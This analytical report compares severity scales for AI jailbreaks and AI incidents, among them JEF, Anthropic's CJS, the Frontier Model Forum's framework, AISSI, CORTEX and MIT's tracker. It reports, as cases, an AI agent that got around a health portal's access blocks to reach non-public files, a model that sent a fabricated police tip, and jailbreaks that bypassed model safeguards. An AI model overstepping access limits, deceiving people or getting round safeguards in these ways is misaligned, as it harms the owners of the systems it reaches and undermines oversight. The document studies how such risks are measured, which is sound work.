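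The closest thing to a validation study is the contributor survey, which OWASP calls an external validation signal, although the respondents had worked on the project. Their answers don't agree well with the scores. Contributors put goal manipulation near the top, but OWASP's example of it has the lowest score of the ten. They put cascading failures near the bottom, though the example of that is rated Critical. Part of the mismatch may come from the examples, since the goal manipulation scenario is mild and contributors were probably thinking of worse cases.

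The average ratings in the survey differed by at most 31% of the available range. OWASP takes this as support for a weighted score with many factors, reasoning that the ten risks are closely connected. However, the formula doesn't weight its factors, and averages also end up close together when people disagree, because the high and low ratings cancel out.

OWASP doesn't cite any study that compares AIVSS scores with real attacks on agents or with the damage they caused. Until somebody runs one, the ten ratings are probably more useful than the total, because they show a company what to change. Whether its assistant scores 7.1 or 6.7, a company can act on learning that the assistant has long-term memory, powerful tools and no readable logs.

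## Severity scales for jailbreaks of AI models

On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on an AI model, Claude Fable 5, because of a jailbreak. Anthropic had released it that month as a restricted version of Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, US officials heard within days of the release that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had got past the model's safeguards and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The report says that when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the model. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it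 shut the model off for everyone.

The administration's and Anthropic's descriptions of the jailbreak don't contradict each other. The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" supported only by "verbal evidence". A non-universal jailbreak works on only one or a few kinds of request rather than many. The administration was vouching for its source and Anthropic was mostly describing the jailbreak's breadth, but neither statement covers how much an attacker would gain.

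The government worried that a leading model that could be tricked into helping with attacks would be a national security risk in the wrong hands. Anthropic answered that this was a borderline case of routine defensive work, and that weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the same demonstrations. It also showed the White House's report to an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who said that the company wasn't paying her. Willison (2026) quotes her account, along with an argument that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. Although weaker models could repeat the demonstrations, the jailbreak might still make other attacks possible, and an official could reasonably worry about tasks that the researchers hadn't tried.

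Anthropic then trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, independently verified this. The government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned around the start of July. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded from the episode that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks.

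### 0DIN's weighted sum

At least one numerical score was already in use. 0DIN runs a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, and it sorts hundreds of submissions a month with its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF), according to Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*. The formula appears in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × Vendors + 0.15 × Models + 0.3 × Subjects + 0.3 × Fidelity)

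Vendors, Models and Subjects are the shares of the tested companies, models and forbidden subjects on which the jailbreak works. Fidelity is the average quality of the output, from 0 to 1. Software measures it by checking each response for what a complete answer would contain. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity:

JEF = 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95

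Three of the four inputs are counts turned into shares, so JEF partly avoids the ordinal-scale objection to CVSS. Four vendors really are twice as many as two. But 0DIN doesn't explain the exact weights, and the formula is compensatory, so breadth can make up for useless output:

| Jailbreak | Vendors | Models | Subjects | Fidelity | JEF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0DIN's example | 3 of 5 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 3 | 80% | 6.95 |
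| Works everywhere, poor output | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 3 | 10% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, complete output | 1 of 5 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 3 | 100% | 4.65 |

An attacker would surely prefer the third jailbreak to the second, because one model that answers fully is enough. The third might even score 3.65 instead of 4.65, because 0DIN tells raters to set Subjects to 0 if a jailbreak can't be adapted to other kinds of content.

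0DIN's eligibility rules reduce the problem. To earn a bounty, a jailbreak must reach 70% fidelity on most of the standard tests, or 80% on the copyright test, so the second jailbreak in the table wouldn't normally qualify. But among qualifying jailbreaks, fidelity has very little effect on the score. Going from 70% to 100% adds only 0.9 points, while the three measures of breadth can add as many as 7.

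The score also depends on which models the tester tries. 0DIN says it caps its own model count at 31. If the jailbreak in its example had failed on 21 more models, it would have worked on 7 of 31 and scored 6.2, although it would have been just as useful to an attacker.

The most serious gap in JEF is that it has no term for harm. Its test subjects range from nerve agents and anthrax to the opening chapter of a Harry Potter novel, and a perfect copy of the chapter gets the same fidelity score as complete instructions for a weapon. The formula also doesn't account for whether an attacker could get the same material elsewhere. 0DIN does apply a rough version of that test when it screens submissions, by requiring a jailbreak to work on at least one model outside three families that it considers too prone to breaking their own rules.

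### Anthropic's gate on capability gain

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels: Informational (CJS-0), Low, Medium, High and Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic sketched the scale when it announced the return of Fable 5, and in July 2026 published a fuller draft developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

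1. **Rate the capability gain.** This is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, and the top rating is 4. If the gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is Informational.

2. **Rate the other three axes.** Breadth covers how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on, and a technique that works on only a single vulnerability gets 0. Ease of weaponization covers the effort and skill needed to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability covers how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full points, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

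3. **Add the points.** The total determines a provisional level.

4. **Consider raising the level.** Judgement can move it up but never down.

The gate in the first step improves on CVSS and the other AI scores because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't reach a higher level, however broad or easy it is. JEF would still give such a jailbreak points, and OWASP's AIVSS can rate a flaw High even if it does no damage. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated Critical, while one that produces an SQL injection of the kind found in common tutorials is rated Informational.

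Anthropic also accounts for unreliable output at this first step. If a jailbroken model produces many candidate attacks and only an expert can tell which ones work, the capability gain is lower because the attacker still needs that expertise. In JEF, poor output lowers the score by at most 3 points out of 10.

However, the capability gain axis favours help for experts, because a high rating requires the model to produce expert-level work or make experts much faster. A jailbreak that let thousands of novices carry out attacks that experts already know how to do would start with a low rating, even though it could do a lot of damage. Points for ease and discoverability would partly offset the low rating. Mitchell also reports that Anthropic counts a large reduction in the expertise, time or money needed for an attack as a gain, so raters might reasonably disagree about such a case.

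A jailbreak's level can be raised but not lowered, whereas the threat adjustment in CVSS version 3.1 could only lower a score. Anthropic's three examples of reasons to raise a level are that the jailbreak revealed a serious new vulnerability in widely used software, that it exploits something that will take a long time to fix, and that it is much more dangerous in combination with other known jailbreaks. The first reason makes up for a weakness in the summed score, which gives no points for breadth to a technique that finds one disastrous flaw and nothing else.

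The rule protects the total but not the ratings that go into it. A developer that wanted a low level could argue that the capability gain was zero, which would end the scoring there. Anthropic's main argument about Fable 5 was close to this. If weaker public models really could do everything that the jailbreak unlocked, Anthropic's own scale would put the jailbreak at or near the bottom.

One party to the dispute therefore wrote a scale on which its own best argument is decisive. That is a reason for caution, but the argument is still good, and it can be tested. Someone with no stake in the result could give the same tasks to Fable 5 and to other models and compare the output. A shared scale might have led to that experiment instead of an argument about credibility and narrowness, though it wouldn't have settled the dispute in June.

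### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Forum will test it on various jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on it before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, which describes the ratings as follows:

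| Group | Factor | Rating of 0 | Rating of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as the model would be without safeguards |
| Severity | Capability scope | One action or target only | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack work |
| Likelihood | Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can run it, and it works automatically |
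| Likelihood | Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum adds the results for the two groups to get a rating from Low to Critical. Like Anthropic, it puts capability gain first, and according to Tom's Hardware, the capability gain rating is both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Developers should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero under their ordinary policies and security ratings. Tom's Hardware finds the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's but could not confirm whether Anthropic helped to write it.

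At 0, the capability gain scale compares the jailbroken model with what is already available, but at 3, it compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. If a jailbreak completely removes the safeguards of a weak model, both descriptions fit, though the gate presumably makes the rating 0. Complete jailbreaks of a fairly strong model and a very strong one would both get a 3, even though the second gives an attacker more capability.

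Scope also reaches its maximum early. A jailbreak that can both find vulnerabilities and write malware already scores a 3, the same as one that also helps with every other kind of cyberattack.

### Adding points on an exponential scale

Anthropic intends each CJS level to be several times as serious as the one below it, but it calculates the level by adding points. The two can be consistent if each extra point multiplies the danger by a fixed amount, as on a logarithmic scale. For example, if each point doubled the danger, a jailbreak with three more points than another would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as dangerous.

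However, adding the scores works only if each point represents the same multiple of danger on all four axes. If moving from 1 to 2 doubles the danger on discoverability but multiplies it by ten on capability gain, equal totals do not mean equal danger. Anthropic calls the scale only "logarithmic in spirit", which is fair because nobody has measured the size of the steps. The sum therefore has the same weakness as the CVSS formula, although five levels imply much less precision than a decimal score.

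Very different jailbreaks can also get the same total. In the Forum's framework, four ratings from 0 to 3 allow 256 combinations, and the gate puts 64 of them at the bottom. If the Forum simply adds the ratings, the other 192 share 12 totals, which it then sorts into a few named levels. A tie is harmless if the jailbreaks call for the same response, but adding the ratings doesn't guarantee that.

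The non-profit FAR.AI has measured one axis of jailbreak severity, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given domain. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the group ran 1,500 attacks, built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques, on each of four models. A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending about $14,200.

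A dollar figure has a clear meaning that a rating of 2 lacks. Finding a universal jailbreak cost nearly five times as much on Gemini as on Grok. But the cost depends heavily on who is looking and how. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours. It worked only in single-turn conversations at first, and extending it to longer tasks took days. So the $14,200 is a lower bound for FAR.AI's basic methods, and a skilled team might do much better.

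### Severity and likelihood in one rating

Anthropic's severity scale measures part of risk as well as severity, because two of its four axes describe how quickly a jailbreak could lead to real attacks. The Forum makes this distinction clearer by labeling the two groups separately, but it still adds them together.

Two very different jailbreaks can get the same total score. One might give an attacker the full power of the model for many kinds of attack, but only an expert with a large budget could find and use it. It would be rated 3 and 3 for severity and 0 and 0 for likelihood. Another might offer a small gain over existing tools and apply somewhat more widely than to a single target, but be fairly easy to find and use. It would be rated 1 and 1 for severity and 2 and 2 for likelihood. Both add up to 6, unless the Forum's floor and ceiling separate them. The first could matter most to a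 government worried about foreign intelligence services, and the second to a company that expects attacks by many ordinary criminals. Publishing all four ratings with the total, as FIRST requires for CVSS vectors, would let readers see the difference.

Merging the two also makes the severity level change when the jailbreak doesn't. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret gets 0 for discoverability on Anthropic's scale, and full points once somebody posts it online. This change is useful for deciding how urgently to fix the jailbreak, but odd for a measure called severity. CVSS keeps this kind of information in a separate group of threat metrics.

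None of the four ratings in either scheme depends on whether anyone has used the jailbreak in a real attack. This could matter a lot, since in software the CVSS ratings for ease of attack were a poor guide to which flaws attackers used. Records of jailbreak attacks would be harder to collect, but cases exist. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks, and refers to reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking.

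The ratings also leave out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber contrasts a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot with the same jailbreak of a model that controls a company's live systems. According to Kumari, Microsoft similarly says that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. Anthropic and the Forum are mainly concerned with a different danger, in which the user is the attacker and the victims are elsewhere. A general rating makes sense for that danger because the developer offers the same model to everyone. A company that connects the model to its own databases would have to assess the resulting risks itself. Resilient Cyber expects most companies to skip this step, as they did with the environmental metrics in CVSS.

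### When the baseline moves

Anthropic measures capability gain against the other tools available at the time. It illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model found it today, the gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects it.

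This makes sense for deciding what to do now. Blocking a model from finding Log4Shell today would stop no attacker and would inconvenience people securing their systems. A CVSS base score, in contrast, stays the same no matter how many attack tools appear. The Frontier Model Forum had noticed the underlying problem before it wrote its scale. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) observes that an advanced capability may later become common defensive practice, and *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the choice of baseline as an open question.

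The baseline can change quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) had reported strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI had also published an assessment of the model's cyber capabilities.

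A jailbreak that unlocked this ability in a Claude model would have had a very high capability gain in April. By October, the same jailbreak would probably rate lower, because attackers could use GLM-5.3 instead. The release of one poorly protected model thus lowers the severity ratings of jailbreaks in other developers' models. The lower ratings correctly reflect how much difference each jailbreak makes, but the total danger has risen, and a developer looking only at its own ratings would see an improvement.

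The choice of baseline is even harder when a jailbreak works on several models at once. Every additional vendor raises the score in JEF, but with a moving baseline it gives the other vendors a reason to lower theirs, since an attacker turned away by one model could get the same help from another. Tom's Hardware, in explaining the Forum's scale, counts models with fewer safeguards among the existing alternatives. If ten developers each counted the other nine models as alternatives, they could all rate the same dangerous jailbreak at zero. They could avoid this by rating it once for all ten models and comparing it only with tools that don't depend on the jailbreak.

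A severity level also needs a date because, as Tom's Hardware points out, a zero in 2026 probably won't mean the same as a zero in 2028. If each year's jailbreaks took attackers one step beyond the previous year's tools, the average rating would stay the same even as the attacks became far more powerful. Tracking the trend would require a fixed baseline alongside the moving one, or at least a record of which tools the rater used for comparison.

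### Who gives the rating

Developers mostly rate jailbreaks of their own models, often using unpublished rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. They also say that a jailbreak one developer puts in its top category might barely interest another. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, though Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for some of these companies and could benefit from more outside testing.

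Software suppliers also score flaws in their own products, and in Zhang and colleagues' figures, the suppliers' CVSS scores were on average only slightly lower than the NVD's. But outsiders can usually read a CVE's description and challenge its score. AI developers have good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret, which makes their ratings much harder for anyone else to check.

Secrecy can also lower the rating directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to sign confidentiality agreements before submitting jailbreaks related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to their bounty programmes. If those companies applied the CJS rules to these jailbreaks, such an agreement could reduce the discoverability rating to 0, even if other people could easily find the same technique. Anthropic now has a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that requires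 no confidentiality agreement and allows researchers to report the same jailbreak to other companies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's publication of its draft, which addresses part of the complaint about hidden rules. They want developers to go further by letting an independent expert hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the decision would appear in published statistics. For the longer term, they propose an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports, rate them on a common scale and coordinate fixes, as CERT/CC does for software.

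Resilient Cyber compares a jailbreak severity scale owned by AI companies to a vulnerability score maintained by software vendors, and would prefer that OWASP or a similar body run it. (Its author is a founding member of the AIVSS project.) Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed that an independent body, based partly on the one that regulates US stockbrokers, test advanced models. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that he cited the restrictions on Fable and Mythos as evidence that predictable procedures and expert review are needed.

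CNAS would give the task to CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry, and judge it on four axes of their own: how many kinds of request it works on, whether it keeps working over long tasks, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people could obtain it. The government would not always be a neutral judge, since in June it was one of the two parties. But testing a jailbreak on many models would provide the evidence needed to rate capability gain, and CAISI has already checked one developer's claims about a jailbreak, when it tested Anthropic's fix for Fable 5.

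## Severity scores for AI incidents that have happened

CVSS and the jailbreak scales describe what an attacker might do, so they include some measure of how easy an attack would be. A severity score for an AI incident that has already happened doesn't need that estimate. It should reflect how much harm the incident did and to whom, which a rater can investigate rather than predict.

Scoring an incident that has already happened avoids one of the main complaints about CVSS, because nobody needs to predict whether the event will occur. The score can still mislead people about future incidents, because the severity of an accident doesn't show how likely it is to recur. Most of the other complaints still apply. Raters sort harms into ordered categories, designers have to choose weights if they want a single number, and two people may read the same report differently.

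Late evidence is a much bigger problem for scoring AI incidents than it is for CVSS. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, which went undetected for 72 days. It also reports that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days, so the evidence may be gone before the victim hears about the event. Investigators can't always recreate the event either, because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* points out.

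An incident score therefore needs a date and some way to record what is still unknown. The US government already has a scoring system for ordinary cyber incidents, separate from CVSS. Its public demo, US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, counts every unanswered question as 0, so missing information can produce a low score. The demo warns that the score won't be accurate until the user has answered every question, which few people could do early in an investigation.

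### A flaw score and a harm score for the same event

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending in Australia when a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme, blocked it from some of the information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent found a way around the blocks and reached non-public files. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days later. The company said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, but that the agent had accessed information including aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

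Someone scoring the flaw would consider what anybody on the internet could have done with it. That depends on what the portal held and whether an intruder could change it. The illustrative scores below use CVSS version 3.1 and assume an easy remote attack that needs no login and no help from a user, with Scope Unchanged.

| What the flaw might allow | Calculation | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|
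| Reading files of limited importance | 1.41 + 3.89 | 5.3 (Medium) |
| Reading highly sensitive files | 3.60 + 3.89 | 7.5 (High) |
| Reading and altering highly sensitive files | 5.18 + 3.89 | 9.1 (Critical) |

Whichever row is right, the score would be the same if the agent had never visited the portal.

Someone scoring the harm would need to know which files the agent opened, whether those files identified anyone, whether the agent changed anything and how much the response cost. On the evidence made public in September, the harm was small. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". An illustrative rating of 1 or 2 seems reasonable on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), mostly because the government had to set up a taskforce and start a forensic investigation. For comparison, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health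 portal* (2026) lists a 2024 attack on MediSecure, an electronic prescription service, that exposed the information of about 12.9 million people and forced the company into administration.

The flaw score and the harm rating could differ widely and both be correct. Even if the flaw was Critical, the agent may have done little harm because it was only looking for statistics. The harm rating is also provisional, since finding no evidence of access to patient records doesn't prove there was none. If investigators found such access, the harm rating would have to rise, but a flaw score that already assumed access to sensitive files would stay the same.

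Prime Minister Anthony Albanese emphasised that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", which neither number measures. An agent that gets around a refusal on a harmless portal might do the same on a dangerous one, which is a reason to investigate it even if the harm rating is 1.

### Schemes that mix flaws with events

PointGuard AI, a security company, publishes a tracker of AI security incidents and scores each entry from 0 to 10. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)* adds up five factors, each also rated from 0 to 10:

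AISSI = 0.25 × Criticality + 0.20 × Propagation + 0.15 × Exploitability + 0.15 × Supply Chain + 0.25 × Business Impact

- Criticality is how important and sensitive the affected systems and data are.
- Propagation is how easily the problem spreads to other systems.
- Exploitability runs from a theoretical weakness to active attacks.
- Supply Chain is how far the problem depends on outside suppliers or open-source software.
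- Business Impact is the operational, financial, regulatory and reputational harm that has occurred by the time of the report.

PointGuard says the index emphasises observed evidence over hypothetical worst cases. But only Business Impact measures harm that has occurred, and it makes up a quarter of the score. The tracker also covers both "documented incidents and demonstrated vulnerabilities", according to PointGuard AI (2026), so events and flaws share one scale. Two invented entries show the effect:

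| Entry | Criticality | Propagation | Exploitability | Supply Chain | Business Impact | AISSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated flaw that has harmed nobody | 9 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Contained attack with ruinous losses | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6.0 |

The harmless flaw gets the higher score, and a similar flaw could reach 7.5 without hurting anyone. This scoring may suit a company deciding what to fix, but it makes the index a poor record of how much damage AI incidents have done.

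Exploitability has little meaning for an event. Any real attack presumably rates near 10, so the factor adds about 1.5 points to every attack and doesn't help tell them apart. In an accident with no attacker, it isn't clear what the rater should answer. For the Medicare portal, an illustrative set of ratings might be 10 for Exploitability, 3 for Criticality and 2 for each of the other factors:

AISSI = 0.75 + 0.40 + 1.50 + 0.30 + 0.50 = 3.45

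Exploitability accounts for 1.5 of those points and the actual harm for only 0.5. If a rater gave Criticality an 8 because the portal belongs to a national health insurer, the score would be 4.7.

Business Impact also leaves out harm to people, so if a chatbot's wrong advice injured a patient, the injury would count only through its cost to an organisation. PointGuard gives no reason for the weights and reports no test of whether raters agree or whether higher scores go with greater losses. It does say its lab works with outside security practitioners to validate the incidents and refine the method. At least one of its figures needs checking, because the tracker's press release, dated 18 February 2026, reports that more than half of nearly 80 incidents had occurred in the first 90 days of 2026, when only 49 days had passed.

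Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, start from incidents but score flaws. They sorted reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, into 29 groups of vulnerabilities, such as prompt injection and demographic bias in training data. Each group gets a Likelihood from 0 to 5, based on how many incidents people have reported, and an Impact from 1 to 5, based on the kind of harm. The formula combines these into a value U:

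U = 1 − e^(−3 × (Likelihood ÷ 5) × (Impact ÷ 5))

CORTEX = 0.35 × U + 0.15 × Context + 0.15 × Governance + 0.10 × Technical exposure + 0.10 × Environment + 0.15 × Residual risk

The last five terms run from 0 to 1 and describe the AI system and its setting. Context, for example, is higher for systems that serve children or patients, and Residual risk is what remains after safeguards. The weights are defaults that an organisation can change. In a general-purpose chatbot, prompt injection has a Likelihood of 5 and an Impact of 4:

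U = 1 − e^(−2.4) = 0.909

CORTEX = 0.35 × 0.909 + 0.4375 = 0.756

That score is in the High band, which starts at 0.70. The 0.4375 comes from the five terms about the chatbot, so it is the same for all 29 groups. In this chatbot, a group can only score between 0.438 and 0.770, which is below the Critical band's start at 0.85. The 29 groups have only 12 distinct scores, with six groups at 0.756 and six at 0.705.

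Muhammad and colleagues want combinations of high likelihood and high impact to raise the score disproportionately, but their curve does the opposite. Increasing the product of Likelihood and Impact from 0 to 5 adds 0.158 to the final score, while increasing it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.014.

Measuring likelihood by reported incidents can also reduce U to zero for harmful but rarely reported failures. Feedback loop abuse, in which a system keeps reinforcing its own bias, has an Impact of 4 but only three reported incidents, so its Likelihood and U are both zero. A kind of failure with one reported incident would presumably also get a U of zero, even if that incident was a catastrophe. The counts themselves may be incomplete, since Muhammad and colleagues say they assigned more than 1,200 incidents to the groups, but the numbers in their table add up to 624.

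Rerunning the calculation many times with slightly different inputs gave scores with a standard deviation of about 0.01 for the ten groups reported. Small changes to the inputs therefore make little difference to the scores, but this isn't evidence that the groups with high scores have done more damage.

### Rating only the harm

The severity ratings in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* are based much more closely on what happened. The tracker rates each of ten types of harm, including physical harm, property damage, financial loss and harm to human rights, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The types come from a taxonomy by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, to which MIT added measurable criteria. A language model assigns the ratings using the reports in the AI Incident Database. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the number of incidents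 as 1,600.

This design doesn't have to combine unlike harms. The tracker's ready-made search for the worst incidents caused by malicious actors selects those with at least one rating of 4 or 5 and sorts them by their highest rating. Nine negligible ratings therefore can't lower the rank of an incident with one catastrophic rating, as they would if the ratings were averaged. The drawback is that an incident rated 4 for only one type of harm ranks the same as one rated 4 for five types.

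According to *June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025), the severity scale ran from 0 to 10 until that month, when its developer simplified it to five points, tried to remove ambiguities from the definitions and had the model rate every incident again. The changes were sensible, but a 4 from early 2025 doesn't mean the same as a 4 today. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database again with a better model and clearer instructions, so anyone quoting a rating should give its date.

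Trends in the ratings are also hard to interpret because people submit reports voluntarily. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that incidents of toxic and malicious content have become more severe over the past seven years, with fewer negligible ratings each year. The harm may have grown, or people may have stopped reporting trivial cases. Similarly, only one incident in the database has a rating above 1 for direct environmental damage, which could mean that AI rarely causes such damage or that few people report it.

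### Do experts agree about how bad an incident was?

A small test in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) suggests that experts' ratings agree only modestly. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports of ten incidents and rated ten types of harm for each, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. They had the same instructions and couldn't use outside information, so their disagreements can't be due to one of them knowing more about an incident.

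MIT measured agreement between reviewers with a version of kappa, the statistic used in the SSVC pilot, that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A 1 against a 4 therefore counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. Agreement on severity was 0.31, which MIT classes as only "Fair". Agreement was higher, at 0.56, on which risk tier of the EU's AI Act applied.

The kappa of 0.31 may make agreement look worse than it was. Most incidents probably cause negligible harm of most types, so two reviewers would often both answer 1. Such matches raise kappa little, because chance alone would produce many of them. Still, the ratings that matter most are above 1, and the result gives little reason to trust a single expert's choice between a 3 and a 4.

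The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on a consensus rating, which MIT compared with the answers of eight language models. Several models matched the consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. MIT concludes that the models' accuracy is comparable to the human baseline. However, the comparison favours the models, because each reviewer would probably match a consensus based partly on their own ratings better than they matched the other reviewer. A fairer baseline would compare each reviewer with a consensus reached by other people.

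Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the models that agreed best with people on severity, but it had the worst average consistency across the tracker's five classifications when it rated the same incident repeatedly, at 69%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best, at 94%. MIT also warns that language models sometimes use only a narrow part of a scale, which would make scores cluster even if the incidents were very different.

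MIT calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one. A post for the AI Incident Database introduced the ratings as a proof of concept, and TIME reported that the approach had not yet been fully validated. The 2026 World Disasters Report nevertheless uses the tracker's results to describe trends.

### Severity compared with cost

Researchers need an outside measure, such as financial cost, to show that incidents with higher ratings did more harm, because agreement between raters can't show this. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) trained a model that uses code, AI models and threat reports to estimate the severity of threats to machine learning systems. They say they validated its scores against real CVEs and incident costs.

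Cost is a useful check on severity scores, but even a close match between the two would not settle whether the scores are accurate. Incidents with a known cost are unlikely to be typical, because a company can price an outage far more easily than anyone can price a wrongful arrest. Comparing rankings would also ignore the size of the differences, so the result would be the same whether the costliest incident cost twice as much as the next one or a thousand times as much.

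The validation also covers only one trained model. It doesn't apply to AISSI, CORTEX or MIT's ratings, because they use different inputs and rules.

### Incidents that did no harm

NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published guidance on 16 October 2026 for organisations that train or evaluate advanced AI agents. Following an executive order, the agencies use the term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition doesn't require harm. The agencies advise organisations to use severity scoring, but the article's summary of the guidance doesn't describe any levels or formula.

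The Medicare event probably qualifies as a control incident, since OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". The agent got around the Australian government's blocks, not OpenAI's, but the definition also covers implicit policies, and a developer surely expects its agents not to break into websites.

If an attacker had used prompt injection to make the agent do the same thing, the event would not count, because the agencies would still consider the agent to be following instructions. This distinction makes sense for studying whether agents exceed their orders, but it makes no difference to the organisation whose files the agent read. TechRadar's author objects that the guidance leaves out such victims, partly because it mainly addresses the developers.

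The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that didn't become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near-misses are hard to score for the same reason flaws are, because the rater has to imagine how bad the outcome could have been and how close it came to happening. A scale of observed harm would rate nearly all of them 1, which would hide the ones that developers most need to learn from. Rating potential harm separately and labeling it as an estimate would be clearer.

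MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering one part of its updated guidance for cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and possibly a separate part for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

### Why adding up the scores misleads

Suppose one company's AI systems caused ten incidents with a severity of 3.0 and another's caused three with a severity of 9.0. The totals are:

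10 × 3.0 = 30

3 × 9.0 = 27

The first company appears to have done slightly more harm. But if each extra point means twice as much harm, and a score of 0 stands for one unit, the totals are:

10 × 2³ = 80

3 × 2⁹ = 1,536

If each point doubles the harm, the second company has done about 19 times as much harm. Doubling is only an assumption, because nobody has measured how much a point is worth on any of these scales. But the order reverses, and the three severe incidents are worse, whenever each point multiplies the harm by more than about 1.22.

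A company's average score can fall even though it has done more harm. If the second company also disclosed ten incidents at 3.0, its average would fall from 9.0 to 4.4, while its total would rise from 27 to 57. Companies would therefore have an incentive to report trivial incidents if they were ranked by average, and to withhold incidents if they were ranked by total.

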